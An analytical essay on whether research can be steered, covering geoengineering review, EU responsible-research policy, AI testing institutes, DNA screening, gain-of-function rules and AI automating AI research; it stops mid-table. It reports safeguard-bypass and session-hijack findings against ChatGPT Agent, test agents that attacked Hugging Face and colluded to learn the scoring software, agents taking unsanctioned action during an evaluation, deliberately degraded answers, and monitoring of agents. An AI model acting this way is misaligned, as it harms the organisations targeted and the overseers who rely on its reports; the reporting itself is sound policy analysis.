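SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a British research project that began in 2010. It studied whether spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do, could cool the Earth. Most of the work was done on computers and in laboratories, but one part was an outdoor test, in which engineers would fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose to it. The test, which could not have affected the climate, was meant to show how a tethered balloon and hose behave in the wind, since a working system might need a balloon twenty kilometres up.

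The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, made the test conditional on a review. A panel met in June 2011 and was satisfied that the test would be safe and legal. But it wanted the team to explain the project's purpose better, think harder about what the technology might lead to, and find out what the public and interested groups thought.

The team announced the test that September, and the publicity brought protests. More than fifty campaigning organisations signed a letter asking the government to cancel it. The council postponed the test so that the team could do the extra work. Then it emerged that two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on similar balloon technology before SPICE began, and that most of the team hadn't known. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test, citing the patent dispute and the lack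 of any rules for outdoor geoengineering experiments. The rest of the research continued.

SPICE is often cited as a success story for responsible innovation, but the panel never rejected the test, and the patent and the protests might have ended it anyway. Without the review, though, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011, before the patent became a problem. Macnaghten chaired the panel and Owen helped design the review, so their account is an insider's.

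The cancellation also did little to stop geoengineering. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone's permission. In 2025 a British government agency announced nearly £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including several small outdoor experiments. Assessment had delayed one team's test, but the capability that worried the protesters was still available to anyone else who could launch a balloon.

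### Responsible research in Horizon 2020

The European Union tried the idea on a much larger scale. Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014 to 2020, had a budget of nearly €80 billion and was meant to encourage "responsible research and innovation" throughout, but the European Commission mostly promoted six topics: public engagement, open access, gender equality, science education, ethics and governance. These are worthwhile, but researchers can make their papers free to read and recruit more women without reconsidering what they are making.

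In *Improve alignment of research policy and societal values* (2020), Peter Novitzky and colleagues concluded from programme documents, project records and interviews that responsible research had made limited progress in Horizon 2020 outside the part of the programme devoted to it. That part had about €460 million, or 0.6 per cent of the total budget. The next programme, Horizon Europe, has no equivalent.

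Another evaluation, MoRRI, collected 36 indicators of responsible research from across Europe. The indicators measured things like open access and the share of women in research, which are easy to compare between countries, but they couldn't show whether any product turned out differently.

### Was anything left unbuilt?

The evidence that technology assessment influences debate is fairly good, since politicians cite reports and newspapers cover conferences. Some evidence, mostly from people who took part, suggests that it influences design. The evidence that it affects whether a technology gets built is little more than the SPICE test and a Danish research budget, and both cases have other plausible explanations.

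This is partly because assessors rarely get the chance to influence what gets built. OTA studied what committees asked about, often technology that the government already owned or was paying for. Assessors could also have prevented some projects without leaving any trace, if companies dropped proposals that they expected to fare badly. To detect this, researchers would have to follow similar proposals from the beginning, some with an assessment and some without, and count how many of each survived.

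### Testing AI models

The newest assessors are government institutes that test advanced AI. Britain opened the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. OTA's staff mostly reviewed other people's research, but the institute's staff experiment on the technology themselves, sometimes before its public release. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists cyber attacks, chemistry and biology among the subjects the institute tests. The staff also try to get past the safeguards meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

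The institute has no legal power to demand a model or block its release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", so the companies still decide. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this voluntary system but didn't rule out a law requiring tests before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

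The clearest effects so far are on safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI described what the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use websites on a person's behalf. The American center found two security flaws and, by combining them with an attack that hijacks the AI model, could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute submitted more than a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these led to changes in the product.

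This is unusually fast influence on design. It suggests that Collingridge's dilemma is milder for software that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can change every copy at once. But the company still released the product and kept it on sale. Although companies have sometimes delayed models themselves, there is no well-documented case of an institute's findings alone keeping a model from the public.

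Tests have less influence over a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall it. In 2026 the two institutes jointly tested the hacking abilities of one such model, the Chinese-made Kimi K3. Their findings could help others prepare defences, but if the published version's safeguards had a flaw, nobody could fix it in every copy.

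Testing can be dangerous too. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Assessors who must run a dangerous system to find out what it does need very good containment, and for some technologies no containment would be good enough.

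## Who controls research when it becomes cheap?

An institute that tests AI models can only advise, but most research also depends on people or organisations that can withhold something it needs. These gatekeepers include:

| Gatekeeper | What it can refuse | Who can manage without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funders | Money for salaries, materials and equipment | Anyone who can pay for the work themselves |
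| Employers | A job, working time and laboratory space | People with their own laboratory |
| Ethics and safety committees | Approval for experiments on people, animals or dangerous organisms | In many countries, people who work outside an institution |
| Suppliers | Materials, machines and computing power | People who already own these or can make them |
| Journals | Publication and the prestige that comes with it | Anyone happy to post results online or keep them secret |
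| Licensing bodies | Legal permission to hold dangerous materials or sell a product | People who break the law, or whose materials it doesn't cover |

A scientist usually needs at least one gatekeeper of each kind to say yes. If one funder turns her down, she can apply to another, but funding won't help if nobody will sell her the materials.

### More possible sponsors

When research gets cheaper, more people can afford to fund it, and some researchers can work without an employer or a supplier. A project that needs a state's budget may have ten possible sponsors, whereas millions of people could fund one that needs only a private income.

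Sandberg's arithmetic about laboratories also applies to sponsors. If each sponsor independently has a 1 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent with ten sponsors and 99.3 per cent with 500, even though no sponsor has become more reckless.

Cutting a project's cost to a tenth can make it very likely that someone will carry it out. Among the very rich, the number of people who own at least a given sum is roughly inversely proportional to that sum raised to the power 1.5, so about 32 times as many people can afford the project at a tenth of the cost. If ten people could afford it before, about 316 can now. If each of them independently has a 1 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does rises from 9.6 to 96 per cent.

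To keep the overall chance at 10 per cent, each sponsor's chance can be 1 in 95 with ten sponsors, but only about 1 in 4,700 with 500 and 1 in 9.5 million with a million. Bostrom's guess about the size of the apocalyptic residual suggests that the last limit is already out of reach for the worst projects.

### The unilateralist's curse

Sponsors who want only to benefit the world may still fund harmful research. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models *N* people who each want to go ahead with a project only if it would benefit the world. The project's true value is *V*, and each person's estimate of it is *V* plus an independent random error. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, a harmful project looks good to any one person with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and to at least one of the *N* people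 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the project to be beneficial. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. Many landowners could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few could do little harm.

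Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that anyone in this position ask what the project is worth given that everybody else has decided against it. In one version of their model, if only one person is able to act, they should go ahead whenever their estimate of the project's value is above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1. This advice is useful for scientists deciding whether to publish, but it requires them to have some idea of how many others face the same choice, and it does nothing about people who don't care about the common good.

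The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If a project needs approval from six gatekeepers, and each independently refuses 10 per cent of good projects by mistake, 47 per cent of good projects are blocked. Cheap research lets many of these go ahead.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, makes the related objection that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to everything. But most inventions that a lone enthusiast pushed through could do only limited damage if he was wrong, so their history is weak evidence about a project whose first mistake could kill billions.

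### Shared norms and shared suppliers

These figures assume that people decide independently, but in practice they read the same journals and worry about the same scandals. Suppose 500 sponsors share a taboo that has a 90 per cent chance of holding. If it holds, each sponsor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going ahead, and if it collapses, each has a 1 in 10 chance. Each sponsor's overall chance is still about 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 14 per cent, compared with 99.3 per cent if they decided independently.

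A common supplier can reduce the risk even further. If all 500 sponsors have to buy from one company, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it would agree to supply a dangerous project, the chance that any such project goes ahead can't exceed 5 per cent, however many sponsors there are. With ten independent suppliers, each equally likely to agree, it could reach 40 per cent. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's suggestion that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine.

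### Cheaper tools and harder ideas

Costs have fallen sharply in some fields. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and costs a few hundred dollars today. Synthetic genes cost several dollars per letter of DNA around 2000 and now cost less than ten cents. Computing has been getting cheaper for longer.

Yet research as a whole seems to be getting more expensive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared progress in various industries, products and firms with the research effort behind it. Chipmakers have kept doubling the density of their chips about every two years, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper found the same decline in research productivity in every case it examined. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that found it outside the United States too.

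"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts every doubling of chip density as the same amount of progress. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions this measure, because a doubling adds far more transistors to a modern chip than to an early one. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies density by about a million. If the number of researchers has grown 18-fold, each is adding tens of thousands of times as many transistors as before, and it's not obvious that ideas have become "harder" to find in any sense an engineer would recognise.

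Whichever measure is right, these findings are compatible with cheap sequencing, because Bloom and his co-authors measured the cost of doing something new, while sequencing another genome repeats what has already been done. The first human genome took an international project thirteen years and about $3 billion, and later genomes are cheap because engineers kept improving the machines.

A black ball can be expensive to discover, even though it must be cheap to use. If discovering it takes a large team, funders and employers have strong control over the first discovery but much less over its repetition. Suppose the first success costs $100 million and the cost of repeating it halves every two years. After twenty years, anyone with $100,000 could do it. Bostrom thinks some technologies could go through an interval like this, when only specialists in a particular kind of laboratory could use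 them. Screening applicants for those laboratories would reduce the risk while governments prepared more lasting measures.

This is only a tendency, though. The Australian team that made the deadly mousepox virus was small, and its discovery was new. Bloom and his co-authors measured averages, so a few important discoveries could still be cheap, and cheaper tools let more people look for them.

### What money can't buy

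Repeating a discovery can also take skills that remain hard to acquire even when equipment gets cheaper. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the success of biological weapons programmes depended heavily on how they organised their people. Much of the necessary knowledge was tacit and spread across a team. Programmes did better when the same people worked together for years and talked freely, and worse when secrecy or politics kept them apart. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed.

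Secrecy hampers a weapons programme, but the programme can't easily give it up, so this barrier may be fairly durable. However, her cases predate cheap gene synthesis and capable AI, and bad management is no obstacle to a project that one person can finish alone.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI can replace an experienced colleague. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks. The tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half of the participants had internet access, and the other half also had the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

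Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models may have helped with individual steps. Of the people who had them, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and those with models generally got further before they failed. Pooling the tasks, Hong and his co-authors estimate that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

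So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and his co-authors had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also well over a year old, and The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now beat virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures. Hong and his co-authors give a reason for caution about such scores, since the 2025 models already did well on written tests and still didn't help many novices complete the work.

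The trial also removed most of the other barriers. It supplied the laboratory and materials, kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. The researchers themselves needed approval from several gatekeepers, including an ethics board, their funders and an advisory board that decided whether they could publish. Still, about one novice in seventeen completed the central tasks. That rate is low, but it would amount to a lot of people if millions had the same facilities.

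### How long can AI companies refuse?

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers is a gatekeeper too, because it can refuse dangerous requests or close a customer's account. It loses this control once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That is 8 points on its general capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, perhaps because developers tune their models to do well on those benchmarks.

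The true figure could therefore be seven or eight months rather than four. We can't infer much about biology in particular from either figure, because a developer can leave dangerous material out of an open model's training data. But even eight months is less time than the United States has allowed for bringing in its new rules on synthetic DNA.

### Screening synthetic DNA

Someone who gets dangerous biological advice from an AI model still needs physical materials. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how concern about synthetic DNA grew after scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and how private groups developed screening software a few years later for suppliers to use voluntarily. A supplier compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If an order looks worrying, the supplier investigates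 the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, a supplier, calls for the government to regulate his industry. Screening costs money and sometimes means turning away a customer, so a company that skips it can win business from companies that screen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists and former officials in asking Congress to make screening compulsory, in a letter published as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

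On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA synthesis screening a condition of federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

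The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. They are a clear case of falling costs removing a gatekeeper, because their owners no longer need to order DNA from a company. The new rules are meant to build a check into the machine itself, which must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised. But this requirement applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but doesn't require it, and that NIST may not get enough money for its new duties.

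Privately funded laboratories are exempt. Two bills in Congress could close this gap. The Senate bill would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, so foreign companies would have to screen to sell there. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this could spread screening around the world without a treaty. It would work less well on companies that don't need American customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers are in China and recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their AI talks.

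In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that their foundation, Sentinel Bio, hopes more than 80 per cent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. That would be a big improvement, but it would not necessarily stop 80 per cent of dangerous orders, because a determined buyer needs only one lax supplier. The foundation also wants such buyers to have difficulty telling which suppliers are lax, so that any attempt carries a risk of getting caught.

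### Conditions on public money

The other main American control is funding for the experiments themselves. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research at home or abroad. Roughly, this means work that makes a biological agent more harmful, or has a substantial risk of doing so, with potentially serious consequences for society. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* notes that the term includes making mirror organisms. Borderline projects can still get federal money after an independent review.

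Earlier American rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the new policy can apply to any biological agent, depending on what the research might produce. This should make it harder for laboratories to switch to the nearest unlisted experiment, as chemical companies seem to have done after the Stockholm Convention. But reviewers now have to predict results, and they probably wouldn't have predicted the mousepox result. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

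Under the rules, institutions that receive federal funding must check all their life sciences research and monitor some work funded by sources other than the federal government. A university with hundreds of federal grants has good reason to stop a privately funded experiment that could put those grants at risk.

But a rule that covers most laboratories may still leave a large risk. Suppose that 400 of the 500 sponsors in the earlier example depend on federal money and that the policy stops all of them. There is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the remaining 100 goes ahead.

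The policy also mostly exempts computer-based research. According to Wain-Hobson, purely computational work is allowed unless it involves a foreign country or institution that the government considers a threat, and the rules apply once the work leads to an actual biological agent. White House officials plan to set up a group to monitor what AI is making possible in biology.

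## Can people still steer research when AI does most of it?

AI does not yet do most of the research in any field. It probably does the largest share in AI research, where companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. Most figures on the size of that share come from those companies.

### How much research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* sets out the scale behind it, which Epoch AI developed. These are the levels that matter here:

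- AL0: AI plays no part.
- AL3: AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, or "leads": AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works with no human in the loop.

More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research is at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured is at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work, and that no standard method exists.

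Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities". The measurements are again the company's own. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

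Both companies mainly measure how well AI does work that somebody has already defined. Models have improved very quickly at this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models could reproduce the results of about 20 per cent of the published papers in one test in 2024, and had mastered the test fifteen months later.

Open-ended research is harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the unpublished research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and people may judge work on their own subject harshly. Still, the study is a useful check because its judges didn't work for the company that made the model.

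### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

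METR is confident that Anthropic's spending on computing power to train models did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, mainly to AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and not to messier work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

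Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. This evidence is weak because it comes partly from informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

The largest problem is that outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown rivals how to go faster.

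### Computing power as a point of control

If AI does the research, a project needs fewer scientists and more chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips are unusually easy to control, because large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, officials can count chips, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on those advanced chips.

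A calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that chips are also becoming the scarcer input. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on algorithms, which determine how much the model gets out of that compute. If each contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress and only the algorithms have sped up, they must improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

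Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms too. Assuming that labour and experiments matter equally, and that the company runs no more experiments than before, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the increase in labour needed at roughly four to nine times when the speed-up began and perhaps ten times now, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. She stresses that this is very uncertain.

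In such a model, if labour grows tenfold and computing power stays the same, the value of an extra chip relative to an extra researcher also rises tenfold. The person who allocates chips gains influence at the expense of the person who hires scientists.

That person can also change direction quickly. Myers found that it took a large increase in grants to move biologists even slightly away from their usual topics. A company can move thousands of agents to a new topic by changing their instructions. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic gave about 6 per cent of its AI research compute to safety work. It calls this a conservative estimate and says compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on people. To double that share of compute, its managers would not have had to wait for anyone to retrain.

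It is less clear that money will buy much more research in total. The supply of automated researchers looks very elastic, because anyone can copy software. If its elasticity were 10, about 91 per cent of extra spending would become research, compared with 67 per cent at an elasticity of 2. But each copy has to run on a chip, and a new chip factory takes years to build. In his AI newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computing power could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. A research subsidy might then enrich chip owners, much as Goolsbee found that federal spending raised scientists' pay.

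Better algorithms also make controls on chips less effective. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million to match two years later. If algorithms improved three times as fast, the compute needed would halve nine times in two years instead of three, and the cost would fall to about $200,000. Controlling chips is therefore a good way to steer the most advanced research, but automated research may shorten the time before many more people can afford to repeat it.

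### Instructions that every copy follows

A scientific society can only ask its members to avoid a subject, but a company can restrict everyone who uses its model by training it to refuse requests about that subject. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 doesn't respond to requests about security, biology or chemistry, and gives deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI.

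This resembles the shared norm among 500 sponsors, because it stops the copies from deciding independently. If the refusal holds, it holds for millions of users, but anyone who finds a way around it can use the same trick on every copy.

The refusals also don't apply to everyone. Anthropic released an otherwise identical model, Claude Mythos 5, without the refusals to a small group of users. Anyone a company turns away can wait some months for an open model that is about as capable. Companies can also steer research to serve their own interests. The restriction on building AI, for example, hinders Anthropic's competitors as well as reckless amateurs.

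Some AI systems don't reliably follow instructions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking exercise broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the exercise's scoring software worked.

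People had chosen the exercise, but nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. An automated researcher in a laboratory could also choose a dangerous method that nobody asked for. If asked for a vaccine, it might design a more dangerous virus because that seemed the quickest way to test the vaccine. A reviewer who saw only the request and the finished vaccine would not know about the virus.

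### Fewer people who can refuse

Scientists have some influence over research because employers need them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and a few resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Drago thinks scarce talent still gives people power over AI. He cites a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, although the researcher reportedly accepted after Meta added $500 million.

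Refusing to work on a project often doesn't stop it. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the work went on without him. But a large staff makes a project hard to keep secret. Suppose each person on a dangerous project has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it. With 1,000 staff, the chance that someone exposes it is over 99 per cent. If AI allows 20 people to do the same work, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

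AI systems could refuse to work on a project or report it too, if their developers designed them to. But the developers would then decide what counts as a good reason for doing so, and a government running a secret programme would presumably use a model that didn't report it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this concern to society as a whole. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where they have few formal rights, because they can strike, leave or stop buying. If AI systems did most of the work, institutions could keep functioning while responding less and less to what people wanted. This could happen without any AI seizing power, if each company or ministry replaced people where it was cheaper. The richest could also use their new wealth to weaken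 the rules that protected everyone else.

People can hold political power without working. Few pensioners work, but in many countries they are among the most powerful groups of voters. People could control AI systems through votes, courts and shares without contributing any labour, as long as the systems did what their owners and the law required. Oil-rich states are a partial test of this, since their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a loss of citizens' economic bargaining power, though Norway still relies on its people's labour for nearly everything except oil revenue.

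Barnett, one of the determinists who compare humanity to a stream, objects that a peaceful transfer of power to AI systems, through law and trade, would probably be acceptable, and that people could live well on dividends, welfare and jobs in which customers prefer a human. This answers a worry about income, but people with comfortable incomes may still have no way to stop a research programme that endangers them.

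### Review takes human time

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits how much the whole can speed up.

Suppose that human review takes a fifth of the time on a project, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast. The project now takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, and review accounts for over 70 per cent of it. A rival that skips review can finish in 0.08 of the original time, which is 3.5 times as fast. A company therefore gains more by skipping human review as the AI systems become faster.

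Judging by Anthropic's own figures, people can directly check very little of what its AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed around 50 of them, or about one in 2,000, to people.

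These monitors look for misbehaviour, and Anthropic's researchers presumably also read the results of their own projects. But at this scale people can steer mainly by setting goals and rules in advance, and must rely on other software to detect when an agent departs from them.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that governments should steer AI itself towards helping people by encouraging inventions that raise the demand for workers, such as assistants that make them more productive. The tools they consider include taxes, subsidies and changes to patent law.

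Barnett and colleagues think competition would defeat such a policy. In their example, someone cleaning with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. METR found that people assisted by AI account for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests that assistance is still competitive in AI research. But METR also saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

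Even if the policy succeeded, it would do more to protect wages than to protect the world from a black ball. An AI assistant that makes biologists more productive would meet Korinek and Stiglitz's standard, but it might also help a biologist make a dangerous virus.

### When research is abundant

In the simple model of clean and dirty technology, paying for clean research draws scientists away from dirty research. This stops working if there are enough automated researchers for both. Suppose a country does 100 units of research, of which 20 are dangerous. If total research grows tenfold and the government cuts the dangerous share to 5 per cent, there will be 50 dangerous units, two and a half times as many as before. Funders would then have to limit dangerous work directly.

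Abundant research does not necessarily make protection less likely to arrive before the threat. In the earlier example, a threat and its protection each had a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any year. Raising both rates tenfold leaves even odds that protection comes first and cuts the average unprotected period from 25 years to 2.5.

The danger is that the threat and the protection won't speed up equally. Suppose the threat is software, or a recipe that somebody can find on a computer, and its rate rises tenfold to 20 per cent. The protection is a vaccine, which has to go through animal studies, human trials and manufacture, so its rate only doubles to 4 per cent. The chance that protection comes first is then 4/(20 + 4), or about 17 per cent.

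Physical experiments slow both beneficial and dangerous research. A study of whether a drug helps patients live five years longer takes at least five years, however clever its designer. Dangerous research that requires growing cells or infecting animals also takes time, and suppliers and laboratories can refuse to provide the materials or do the experiments. But some threats, such as new ways of attacking computers, require no laboratory.

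In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At ten times the usual speed, the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear test would have shrunk to about eight months. Parliaments and treaty negotiations would not speed up nearly as much, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should start preparing now rather than leave every problem to more advanced AI.

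Bottlenecks are the main reason to doubt this timetable. If experiments take 30 per cent of the time in a field, and AI does everything else instantly, the field advances only 3.3 times as fast. Robots and better simulations could shorten the experiments, but nobody knows by how much, and the amount will probably vary widely between fields. AI research may be among the first to accelerate because its experiments run on computers.

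Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject technological determinism and argue that AI will transform the economy over decades because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. Factories bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century but gained little from them until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption will give people many chances to correct mistakes.

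That is a good argument about technologies that do harm only when many people use them. But a Type-1 black ball can do its harm with only one user, while a defence against it may have to reach nearly everyone. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, it could delay the use of a vaccine more than the release of the virus it protects against.

Research can also increase without covering more subjects. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.6 per cent. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists to subjects with plenty of data.

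If so, a funder could steer automated research by choosing which data to collect. Neglected subjects may include some that matter for protecting people. However, the effect is small, and scientists who adopt AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. In most of the papers, scientists also used older tools that help with particular steps, so we can't infer from the study what AI agents would choose to work on.

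### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some of their own work in 2026:

| Company | What came before | What it stopped | How long | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
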